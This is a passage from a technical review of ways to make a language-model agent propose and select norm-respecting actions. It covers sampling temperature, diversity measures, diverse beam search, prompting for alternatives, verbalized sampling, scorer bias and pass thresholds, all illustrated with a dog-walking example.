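A reranker needs only one good candidate, so the best temperature for coverage may differ from the best for a single attempt. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this with four small Qwen3 models on maths, programming and social reasoning problems. The models attempted each problem 1,024 times at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Coverage was 7.3 percentage points higher when all the temperatures were pooled than with 1,024 attempts at 0.6 alone.

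The pooled lists were also twelve times as long. A fairer comparison used one model and 30 competition problems. Increasing the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312 at a single temperature solved no more problems, but spreading a similar number over many temperatures solved two more. The model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. Wu and colleagues take this to suggest that some problems can be solved only at certain temperatures. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would produce no successes about 14% of the time.

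The social reasoning test, which asks what characters believe about each other's beliefs, is the closest of these to judging norms. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's coverage on this test rose from 37% to 55%. Some of the gain may come from lucky guesses, because the test is multiple choice and Wu and colleagues checked for such guesses only on the competition maths problems.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the effect of temperature in more detail. They tested four models, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures up to 4.2. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the model's most likely answer was right, the success rate started at 100% at temperature 0 and only fell as temperature increased. If that answer was wrong, the success rate started at 0%, rose to a single peak and fell back towards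 zero.

They then calculated the best way to spread a given number of draws over several temperatures. It beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some list lengths. But most of this advantage disappeared when they tuned the single temperature to the length of the list.

Suppose two equally hard questions have different best temperatures. Each has success rate P per draw at its own best temperature, almost zero at the other's, and C at a compromise temperature. Splitting N draws evenly between the two best temperatures gives each question N/2 useful draws and a failure probability of about e^(−PN/2). Using the compromise temperature for all N draws gives a failure probability of about e^(−CN). Splitting is better only if P is more than twice C, and for most questions of similar difficulty, the ranges of temperatures that work overlap too much for that.

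The best temperature therefore depends on N, and mostly on questions whose success rate is around 1/N, because much easier questions get covered anyway and much harder ones almost never do. By Orly and colleagues' calculation, the situations that matter most for an agent that proposes eight candidates have a proposal rate between about 2% and 33%. A team should choose its temperature by measuring coverage on situations in that range. In programming, *S* (2025) found that coverage improved as temperature rose to about 0.7 and then levelled off or fell, but that figure may not apply to short actions.

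### Twenty candidates, three actions

A list of twenty candidates may express only two or three distinct actions. In the four-action example, twenty draws contain on average 2.3 of the four actions at temperature 1 and 3.5 at temperature 2. With real candidates, the repetition is easy to miss because almost every one is worded differently.

These near-duplicates make a list look more varied than it is, and the scorer mostly rates the same few ideas. Near-duplicates are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas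 answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With min-p at temperature 2, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Using several models as generators may not help much, because answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

These scores overstate the repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity of at least 0.70, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify the ideas. Two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, which raises the score even if their ideas differ. This doesn't explain all of the repetition, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*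 were above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

Counting ideas directly gives a clearer picture. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest contained many different comparisons, each fairly rare. To summarise such a mixture, they use the *effective number*, the number of equally common ideas that would be just as varied:

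effective number = e^H, where H = −(q₁ × ln q₁ + q₂ × ln q₂ + …)

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of each idea. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Suppose James's list has 14 short walks, five walks off the leash and one long walk on a leash. These are three kinds of action, with an effective number of 2.1. The acceptable action may be one of the rare kinds, so a team should look at the full list of kinds as well as the effective number.

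*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how many different answers a model can give, also counts kinds of answer, treating two answers as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), its developers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to automate this judgement. A model writes ten answers at temperature 1, and its score is the number of distinct groups among them. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that 20 leading models were significantly less diverse than human writers. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family, so a more capable generator won't necessarily propose a wider range of actions. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can narrow the range further.

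### Variety of wording and variety of action

Many measures of diversity look only at the words. A common one, *distinct-2*, counts the different pairs of adjacent words in a set of texts and divides by the total number of pairs. Here are two candidates for James:

- James takes the dog for a short walk.
- He briefly strolls round the block with his collie.

They describe nearly the same action, but have no word pairs in common, so distinct-2 is 100%. Now compare these:

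- James walks the dog for an hour on her leash.
- James walks the dog for an hour off her leash.

In the second pair, one sentence follows the norm and the other breaks it, but distinct-2 is only 61%. A team that selected for varied wording would prefer the first pair, which contains no acceptable action. Selecting with embeddings could lead to the same mistake, because the two sentences in the second pair are about the same things.

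Merging near-duplicates before scoring them is also risky. If a program groups the last two sentences together and keeps one at random, it will throw away the acceptable action half the time. Grouping candidates to measure variety but scoring all of them is safer.

#### Diverse beam search

CALM's lists came from ordinary beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) notes that most of its results grow out of a single strong beginning and end up as minor variations of one sentence. The method it proposes works as follows:

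1. Divide the partial sentences into groups.
2. At each step, let the first group choose its next tokens by probability, as in ordinary beam search.
3. Let the next group choose, but subtract a penalty from a token's log-probability for each time an earlier group has chosen it at this step.
4. Repeat for the remaining groups, then move on to the next step.

In the four-action example, the natural logarithms of the probabilities are about −0.1, −2.7, −3.7 and −5.3. Suppose there are four groups with one sentence each, and the penalty is 6. The first group picks the most likely action, which lowers its value to −6.1 for the later groups. The next two groups pick the second and third actions, and the fourth picks the acceptable one. Four candidates are therefore enough to include the acceptable action, compared with 598 random draws. With a penalty of 0.5, however, all four groups would still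 choose the first action.

The example is an easy case because each action has its own word. In a real sentence, the second group can keep the same plan and avoid the penalty by replacing "walks" with "strolls". *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) chooses the set of sentences jointly instead of one group at a time, but its translation experiments also measured variety by overlapping runs of words.

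#### Excluding the top choices

A newer method, XTC ("exclude top choices"), removes the most likely tokens instead of the least likely ones. At randomly chosen steps, it removes every token above a probability threshold except the least likely of them. If only one token is above the threshold, it removes nothing, so it doesn't affect steps with a single sensible continuation.

With a threshold of 0.05, XTC would remove the first of the four actions and leave those with probabilities of 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005. Rescaling would then raise the acceptable action's probability from 0.5% to 5% without any increase in temperature. With a threshold of 0.004, only the acceptable action would remain, so XTC can exceed the 1/m limit, which no temperature can do. However, choosing such a threshold requires knowing roughly how rare the acceptable action is, and XTC will sometimes remove the best action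 if it is one of the top choices.

*XTC* (2026) tested the method on 24 creative writing prompts with Gemma 3, an open-weight model. Distinct-2, a measure of varied wording, was 0.542 with top-p, 0.598 with min-p and 0.695 with min-p and XTC together. For the same gain in varied wording, XTC reduced accuracy in following instructions about a fifth as much as raising the temperature did. These results cover only wording. It is still unknown whether XTC leads to more varied actions, but a team could test this by labelling what each candidate does.

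All these methods work on tokens. One can instead ask for variety in meaning by requesting several different actions from the generator in one answer, as in verbalized sampling.

### Scoring an action before it is finished

A norm scorer can also help during generation. In *scorer-guided generation*, the scorer rates partial actions, and the program drops the poor ones and continues the good ones.

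Scoring each choice as it is made can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose an acceptable action requires three choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. A complete draw gets all three right once in 1,000 attempts on average. If the scorer can evaluate each choice as the generator makes it, the program can redraw the first choice until it is right, then the second, then the third. Each takes ten attempts on average, for a total of about 30. In general, if each of k choices has probability q, getting them all right takes an average of 1/q^k complete draws, or k/q draws of single choices.

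Judging step by step also reduces false passes. If the scorer approves 95% of right choices and 5% of wrong ones, 68% of the choices it approves are right. All three approved choices are right 31% of the time, provided the scorer's errors at different steps are independent. If the same scorer judged only finished actions, 2% of those it approved would be acceptable at a proposal rate of 0.001.

The ideal score for a partial action is the probability that it will turn into an acceptable one if the generator continues from there. Call this h. By the rules of conditional probability, the program should then choose each next token with probability

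G(next token | text so far) × h(text so far + next token) / h(text so far)

With the exact h, every draw would be acceptable, and acceptable actions would keep their relative frequencies under the generator. One could estimate h by finishing the same partial action many times and scoring the results. But if only one continuation in a thousand is acceptable, this takes thousands of draws, which guidance was supposed to avoid. So in practice the program uses a scorer that estimates h from the partial text, and the estimate can be wrong in several ways.

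The first words of an acceptable action can look like a violation. For example, "James takes the leash off" may continue "the hook by the door and walks her for an hour". If the program discards the sentence before it reaches those words, later scoring cannot recover it. A scorer trained only on complete actions is especially likely to make this mistake, because its training included no fragments.

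A bad action can also start well. "James picks up the leash" sounds promising, even if the sentence ends with him leaving it in the car. Suppose the right first choice has a probability of 0.1, and another with a probability of 0.3 looks just as good but never leads to an acceptable action. The program will follow the wrong one three times out of four, and then redraw the next choice forever unless it has a limit on redraws and can go back.

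Some harms come from a combination of steps. Taking a dog for an hour's run may be fine, and so may going out at noon, but doing both on a hot day could injure the dog. A scorer that evaluates each new choice on its own will accept both.

The generator's own confidence can be used in place of a norm scorer without extra computation, but dropping partial actions it is uncertain about could remove the acceptable ones when they are rare. Wu and colleagues found that on easy maths problems, correct solutions tended to be the ones the model was more certain about while writing. This pattern was unreliable on a hard problem where only 2 of 1,024 attempts were correct.

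A more cautious program keeps several partial actions, including a few with mediocre scores, and then runs the scorer on each finished action as a whole. In the three-choice example, a final check with the same error rates would raise the share of approved actions that are acceptable from 31% to about 90%, if its errors were independent of the earlier ones. The program also has to apply the partial scores before any truncation, since a scorer can't raise the probability of a token that top-p has already removed.

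## Prompting the model for alternatives

Decoding methods adjust the probabilities that a generator computes from its context. Changing the prompt changes that context, and so changes the probabilities the generator computes. A new prompt can make an acceptable action the most likely one, which changing the temperature cannot do when the actions differ in a single word. Prompting also works on commercial models whose token probabilities are not available.

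### How an instruction changes the odds

In text that people have written, an instruction to keep a dog on a leash comes before leashed walks far more often than before unleashed ones. A model trained on such text learns the association. If x is the instruction, Bayes' rule gives

G(a | s, x) ∝ G(a | s) × P(x | s, a)

The last term is the probability that the instruction appears in situation s, given that action a follows. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Real models follow this rule only roughly, partly because developers also train them to obey instructions. But the rule shows that a useful instruction must be much more likely to appear before acceptable actions than before unacceptable ones.

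Of the four actions, with probabilities 0.90, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, only the last is acceptable. If an instruction is 200 times as probable alongside that action as alongside any other, adding it to the prompt raises the action's probability from 0.5% to about 50%. A 95% chance of drawing the action at least once then requires five draws instead of 598. With the scorer from the temperature example, the share of approved actions that are acceptable rises from 9% to 95%.

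### Stating the norm

The simplest instruction is the norm itself:

> James wants to tire out his border collie so that she is calm at home. Dogs must stay on a leash in public. Write one thing James could do that tires her out and keeps to this rule.

This prompt repeats the goal because an instruction that mentions only the leash wouldn't favor long walks over keeping the dog at home. In an earlier invented example, 60% of the generator's draws had the dog running loose, 38% kept her at home and 2% were long walks on a leash. If the leash instruction makes both of the last two 20 times as likely relative to running loose, the share of draws that respect the norm rises from 40% to 93%, but the proposal rate rises only from 2% to 4.7%. Even a stronger leash instruction can't lift the proposal rate above 5%, because only one in twenty of the draws that respect the norm is a long walk.

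Naming both the norm and the intention may still not be enough. Emelin and colleagues gave their generator both, and it still wrote that James walked his dog without a leash. That model dates from 2020, and current models follow instructions far better.

Some newer evidence concerns how models choose actions rather than how they propose them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, 12 language models each picked one of four responses to a moral dilemma. Two were the dilemma's original options and two were added alternatives. The researchers varied the criteria that the prompt told the models to use. Averaged over the 12 models, the results were:

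| Criteria in the prompt | Added alternatives chosen |
|---|---|
| None (neutral wording) | 49% |
| Ethics | 52% |
| Ethics and feasibility | 57% |
| Ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict | 58% |
| Resolving the conflict | 60% |

Compared with neutral wording, an instruction to judge by ethics alone raised the share for seven models and lowered it for five. Wording that emphasized resolving the conflict raised it for all 12. This suggests that describing what a solution must achieve steers a model more consistently than a general appeal to ethics. The figures don't measure good judgement, because an added alternative is not always the better choice.

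### Asking for several options in one reply

A prompt can also request a whole list:

> List eight ways for James to tire out his dog while keeping her leash on. Each must be a different activity, not the same one reworded.

Each item the generator writes depends on the earlier ones, so the coverage formula doesn't apply. This dependence usually makes the acceptable action more likely to appear. Suppose the generator has listed the most likely of the four actions and does not repeat itself. The chance that the next item is the acceptable action rises from 0.5% to 5%. Once the second most likely action is also listed, the chance is 17%, and a list of four is certain to contain the acceptable action. Real lists do worse because some items are near-duplicates and a bad first idea can influence the later ones.

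In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 18 open-weight models and 200 open-ended questions. They collected 50 answers per question from each model. They used three prompts, asking for one answer per reply, two answers per reply, or every answer the model could think of. The last prompt produced an average of 4 to 14 answers per reply, depending on the model. Their main measure, *diversity coverage*, is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total for 50 answers.

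| Answers requested per reply | One | Two | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity coverage, best single model | 18.5% | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Diversity coverage, model picked at random | 9.9% | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| Distinct answers out of 50, model picked at random | 13.7 | 18.3 | 27.8 |
| Average quality from 1 to 10, model picked at random | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

For a typical model, listing answers doubled the number of distinct answers and cut their average quality by about a quarter. Quality also declined from the start of a list to its end. On a smaller set of questions, answers in lists were on average about two thirds shorter than answers given alone. Short answers are a particular problem when scoring by norms, because details often decide whether an action is acceptable. For example, a scorer can't tell whether "Walk the dog" follows a leash rule. An agent could have the generator write out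 each listed idea in full before scoring it.

Diversity coverage also differs from the coverage a reranker needs. The best single model in the table, OLMo 2 1B, is one of the smallest tested. It wrote about 43 distinct answers per question, with an average quality of 3.0. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 and 24 distinct answers, with average qualities of 4.7 and 5.0, and their diversity coverage was about 21%. An agent needs one action that meets a standard, so it might do better with the shorter, higher-quality lists.

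A model that writes good lists may be a poor source of single answers. Liu and colleagues identified the best list-writing model for each question and then had it write one answer at a time. Diversity coverage was 14.7%, lower than the 18.5% they got by using the same model for every question. A team should therefore compare generators using the prompt that the agent will receive.

### Verbalized sampling

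Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest requesting a probability with each answer. A version for James could be:

> Suggest five things James could do to tire out his dog with her leash on. Give each one a probability, and include only ideas with a probability below 0.10.

The method is meant to counter *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps returning a few typical answers although it could produce many others. Zhang and colleagues trace this to how developers train assistants. People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer tunes the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from the *base model*, the version before this tuning. If people rate familiar-sounding text more highly than equally good but unusual text, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*, the tuned model learns to give typical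 answers.

Researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, and this held for both base models they used.

To work out the consequences, they treat the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its base-model probability, where α is the strength of the bias. Standard tuning then leads to

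tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Any bias makes γ larger than 1, which has the same effect among equally useful answers as lowering the temperature. With γ = 2, the acceptable action in the four-action example falls from 0.5% to 0.003%, and 95% coverage takes about 98,000 draws. But if raters find the acceptable action much more useful than the others, the second factor can outweigh the first. The formula therefore predicts collapse only among answers that raters consider about equally useful.

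The evidence for typicality bias is suggestive but not conclusive. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so the more typical answer may sometimes deserve its higher rating. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, also use log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't use them to predict how severe the collapse should be. Collapse also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, found that answers can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

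According to Zhang and colleagues, a collapsed model gives the most typical response to a prompt. When asked for one joke, it returns the most typical joke, but when asked for jokes with probabilities, it returns a typical *distribution* of jokes, which can contain much of the base model's variety. In their example, direct requests for the name of a US state kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas. When they asked for probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4's figures, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

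In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, as measured with embeddings. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| | One per reply | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

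Zhang and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. After the model was tuned on human preferences, direct requests for poems kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity, and verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. A lower probability limit in the prompt produced more diversity. Quality fell when the researchers requested too many answers at once, so for creative writing they requested five at a time.

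For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from requesting a list. Also requesting probabilities helped more with poems and stories. Liu and colleagues found that requesting probabilities didn't help on open-ended questions. With 200 answers per question from GPT-4o, diversity coverage was 24.8% for a plain list and 19.6% when the prompt also requested probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 26.1% and 23.8%. Both studies can be right, because diversity coverage includes quality, while the human ratings covered only how different the outputs were. Reranking requires good candidates as well as varied ones, so a plain list is the better default. A team can then test whether adding probabilities improves the results.

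An agent should not use the stated probabilities to choose an action. The model writes them as text, and at best they indicate how common an answer is. In one version of their simulated conversations, Zhang and colleagues picked each reply at random in proportion to its stated probability. An agent that did this would usually discard a rare acceptable action that the prompt had just elicited. Unusual actions can also be unusually harmful, so a request for unlikely ideas should include the norm.

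A team can also sample from the model across several languages. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this raised the limit on how diverse the model's outputs could be and broadened the range of values in its answers.

### Asking for a compromise or a new framing

Some prompts describe the kind of action they want. This one requests a compromise:

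> James could let his dog run loose in the park, or take her round the block on a leash. Suggest one action that keeps the main benefit of each, and state the rule for trading them off.

A model prompted for a compromise might propose an hour's walk on a long leash. Prompting it for an action that removes the conflict might instead produce a trip to a fenced field where dogs may run free, or an afternoon of scent games at home.

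*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* tests both kinds of request with MoralAltDataset, a set of 307 dilemmas that each start with two options. A person faces the choice in 156 of them, which are adapted from film plots, and an AI system faces it in the other 151. Each dilemma also has two added alternatives. The *compromise* must preserve a core aim of both options through a concrete trade-off. The *reframed* alternative must change the problem, for instance by introducing a new principle or somebody left out of the original options. Both must be realistic and about 25 words or fewer. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

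Thirteen language models also wrote alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that had human-written ones. Paid raters compared the human alternatives with those of three models, using a sample of 100. The table shows how often each writer won, averaged over comparisons with the other three.

| Writer | Compromise, feasibility | Compromise, overall | Reframed, feasibility | Reframed, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
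| Human | 33.3% | 29.3% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 43.8% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3% | 57.2% | 59.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 59.5% | 57.2% | 33.8% | 53.5% |

All three models beat the human writers overall, for both kinds of alternative. Philosophy specialists who used ethical checklists agreed, giving GPT-5's options an average of 89 out of 100 and the human writers' options 74. But the human writers set a modest standard. They had about eight minutes per dilemma and needed only enough English for the task, while the raters were native speakers, so some of the models' advantage may come from more polished writing.

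Raters clearly preferred GPT-5's reframed options overall, but these were no more feasible than the human ones. Claude's were much more feasible but less popular. A scorer that rates general appeal could therefore pick a plan that doesn't work, so an agent needs a separate check on feasibility. The raters judged only text, and nobody tried to carry out any of the options.

The study doesn't show how much these requests raise the proposal rate. Every writing prompt included a request for either a compromise or a reframed option, so there is no ordinary prompt to compare them with.

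### Do models favour model-written options?

The same dataset also gives a reason for caution about scorers. Fifteen language models and five people per dilemma chose among the four options. The table shows how often they picked an added alternative, broken down by who wrote it.

| Chooser | Human-written | GPT-5-written |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
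| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2% | 74.8% |

The author made almost no difference to people, but the models' average doubled. The gap was large for nearly every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main exception.

A norm scorer built on a language model may give higher scores to text written in a language model's style. If one generator writes the whole list and the bias raises every score equally, the ranking doesn't change, but bad candidates can clear a fixed pass mark, which raises the false-pass rate. If the list also includes a fallback written by a person, such as "stop and ask the owner", the scorer may wrongly rank it below a more fluent candidate. The same bias may lead a team to overestimate p if it uses a language model to label its saved candidates.

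The experiment doesn't prove that models have this preference. The human-written and GPT-5-written alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, and some dilemmas may allow better alternatives than others. The researchers also filtered GPT-5's alternatives before adding them to the dataset. People's choices stayed steady, which counts somewhat against both explanations, but people and models could react differently to the same dilemmas.

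GPT-5 also worded the two original options throughout the dataset, so its own alternatives were closer to them in style than the human-written ones were. If models do favour GPT-5's style, this would put the human-written alternatives at a disadvantage without giving GPT-5's alternatives an advantage over the original options. A fairer test would put human and model alternatives into the same dilemmas. The alternatives needed for this test already exist, since 13 models wrote them for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on.

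### Asking in the middle of a task

A model that writes good alternatives on request may never propose them while it is working on a task. MoralAltDataset describes each conflict and then asks for a way to resolve it. An agent halfway through a task has a log of commands and results and an unfinished plan, and often nothing indicates that a norm is at stake. A proposal rate measured with a special prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would propose acceptable actions without that prompt.

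The software around the model can supply the prompt, however. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built an agent that learns rules about how its environment responds to actions. In two of their four test environments, it requests alternatives at each decision:

1. The language model drafts the next action.
2. In a separate call, the model receives the goal, the current observation, the last six steps, the draft and the format of valid commands. The prompt requests a few actions that differ from the draft, such as a missing preparatory step or a way out of a repeated failure.
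3. The model predicts the result of the draft and of each alternative.
4. The program uses these predictions, along with any rules it has learned, to choose what to do.

The prompt limits the model to objects that already appear in its information, which should reduce the number of impossible actions. It also allows an empty list, so the model doesn't have to invent something. A version for norms could be:

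> Here is the action you were about to take. Suggest up to four different commands that would also advance the goal and that respect the owner's rules. Use only objects you have already seen. If there are none, return an empty list.

Wang and colleagues report no test that removes only the request for alternatives. The closest comparison is between a plain agent, which drafts one action and takes it, and a version of EvoBelief without learned rules. The table shows success rates on 90 tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. "Memory" means that the agent could also look up what happened in earlier tasks.

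| Model | Plain agent | EvoBelief without learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with memory | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with memory | 46.7% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4 gained about 12 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between two and nine. The second agent also predicts outcomes and selects among actions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the alternatives. The tasks measured scientific competence rather than respect for norms.

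Requesting alternatives at every step takes a lot of compute. A routine decision in ScienceWorld took about six calls to the model. An agent could use less compute by sending the request only when something suggests that a norm is at stake, but it would miss some cases. Suppose that at a difficult step p is 0.001 with the ordinary prompt and 0.2 with the request. Fourteen draws then give 1.4% coverage without the request and 96% with it. If the agent recognises only 60% of such steps, its average coverage across them is about 58%. It is likely to miss the steps where the conflict is hardest to see.

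Sending the request every time may produce worse candidates in ordinary situations, as long lists did for Liu and colleagues. An agent can limit this risk by drawing half of its candidates with the ordinary prompt and half with the request. If the draws are independent, the agent needs at most about twice as many candidates as it would with the better prompt alone, and it doesn't have to know which prompt is better.

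To measure how much the request matters for its own agent, a team can save contexts from the middle of real tasks, draw candidates from each one with and without the request, and label both sets. If p is much higher with the request, the generator could already produce acceptable actions, but the ordinary prompt rarely elicited them. If p is close to zero either way, the generator may be unable to produce an acceptable action, or none may exist.

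## What to do when no candidate passes

Better prompts, better sampling settings and longer lists all make an acceptable action more likely to appear, but some lists will still be *empty*, meaning that they contain no acceptable action. Plain reranking can't detect an empty list because it always returns the highest-scoring candidate. If ten candidates score between 0.01 and 0.04, the agent carries out the one at 0.04, just as it would carry out the best of ten that scored above 0.9.

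An agent needs a way to detect that no candidate passes and a plan for what to do then. It can revise a candidate, go back to an earlier decision, ask a person or do nothing.

### A threshold and its false all-clears

The obvious test is a pass mark. The agent acts on the top candidate only if its score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise treats the list as empty. But each unacceptable candidate is another chance for the scorer to make a mistake. With false-pass rate f and N unacceptable candidates, the probability that at least one passes is

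1 − (1 − f)^N

If the test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable candidates and its errors are independent, at least one candidate will pass in about 64% of lists of 20 unacceptable candidates. The test would not identify these lists as having no acceptable candidate.

| Candidates on an empty list | At least one passes, f = 5% | At least one passes, f = 1% | f needed to keep this at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
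| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 0.05% |

The table assumes the scorer's errors are independent. If the 20 candidates are the same action worded 20 ways, the scorer will tend to approve all of them or none, and the risk is closer to 5%.

The scorer that Emelin and colleagues tested in *Moral Stories* gives an idea of realistic error rates. It classified human-written actions correctly 93% of the time when the norms were unlike those in its training data, and 90% of the time when the moral and immoral actions had very similar wording. If its errors fell equally on both kinds of action, f would be 7% to 10%, and at least one action from a list of ten unacceptable ones would pass between 52% and 65% of the time.

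When acceptable actions are rare, an agent can rely much more on the scorer's rejection of every candidate than on its approval of one. Suppose 2% of draws are acceptable, the agent makes ten draws, and the scorer approves 95% of acceptable actions and 5% of unacceptable ones. When no candidate passes, there is a 99% chance that none of the ten is acceptable. When at least one passes, that chance is still 65%.

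A team can set the threshold for whole lists instead of single candidates. It collects 99 lists that people have labelled as empty, notes the top score in each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If the threshold is the 95th score, a new empty list from the same kind of situation will exceed it at most about 5% of the time. Errors within a list need not be independent, but the new lists must be the same length as the labelled ones.

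A stricter threshold also rejects more acceptable actions. This usually leads to an unnecessary question or a few more draws, which does less damage than carrying out a harmful action.

A fixed threshold doesn't suit scorers trained only on comparisons between two responses to the same request, as many are. Adding ten points to every score for one request would leave those comparisons unchanged, so a score of 3 may be good for one request and poor for another. Such a scorer can still rank candidates, but it needs training on absolute judgements before it can detect that none of them is acceptable.

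### Revising a candidate

Revision makes sense when a rejected candidate is nearly right. For example, if a proposed walk on a leash is only too short, a generator prompted to lengthen it may fix it immediately, even if it seldom proposes a long leashed walk from scratch.

Suppose a fresh draw is acceptable 2% of the time and a revision 20% of the time. If each revision takes two calls to a model, one for criticism and one for rewriting, then ten revisions use about as much compute as 20 fresh draws. The revisions produce at least one acceptable action 89% of the time, compared with 33% for the draws. In general, for small numbers of attempts, two-call revisions are a better use of compute than fresh draws if they succeed more than twice as often.

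Each revision gives the scorer another chance to make a mistake. An agent that keeps rewriting until something passes will get a false pass within 20 unacceptable attempts 64% of the time, the same as with a list of 20 unacceptable candidates. The risk may be higher if the generator is given the scorer's comments, because it can satisfy them superficially. For example, it might add "while respecting the leash rule" to a sentence without changing what James does.

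#### Redrafting from predicted consequences

*Moral Stories* included an early test of revision, in 2020. Emelin and colleagues compared ordinary reranking of ten candidates with a longer procedure that they called *abductive refinement*:

1. Draw ten actions, score them and keep the best as a first draft.
2. Predict ten possible consequences of the draft, score them for plausibility and keep the best.
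3. Give this consequence to a second generator, along with the norm, situation and intention, and draw ten new actions.
4. Score the new actions with a classifier that also reads the consequence, and return the best.

The second generator works backwards from an outcome to an action that could have led to it, without access to the draft. The method is therefore closer to redrafting than to editing.

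Three people rated each of the 200 outputs per method. Some outputs were meant to follow the norm and others to break it, and the table covers only those meant to follow it. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the lowest and highest possible share of outputs that met both conditions, given the other two columns.

| Method | Follows the norm | Fulfils the intention | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
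| Generator alone | 69% | 85% | 54–69% |
| Generator given a consequence from the dataset | 78% | 85% | 63–78% |
| Ranking ten candidates | 86% | 88% | 74–86% |
| Redrafting from a predicted consequence | 92% | 86% | 78–86% |

Ranking accounts for most of the improvement. Redrafting added six points on the norm but lost two on the intention, so it may not have produced more actions that satisfied both. If half of the 200 outputs were meant to follow the norm, six points is about six outputs, which could be chance. But redrafting also gained six points on the outputs meant to break the norm, which makes a real effect more likely.

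Redrafting generated 30 texts per story, while ranking generated only ten. Emelin and colleagues didn't test ranking with 20 or 30 actions, so some of redrafting's gain over ranking may come from the extra texts. In James's case, the redraft fixed the problem by having him buy a leash and take the dog on a long walk.

The predicted consequences may have helped for a reason that wouldn't carry over to real situations. The crowdworkers tended to give moral actions happy endings and immoral actions unhappy ones. A classifier given only the action distinguished moral from immoral actions 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the test set, and adding the consequence raised this to at least 98%. A happy ending may therefore have served as a cue to write a moral action. In real life, moral actions don't always turn out well, and the same is true in some of the stories. In one, a police interrogator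 treats a suspect with respect, and the suspect refuses to talk.

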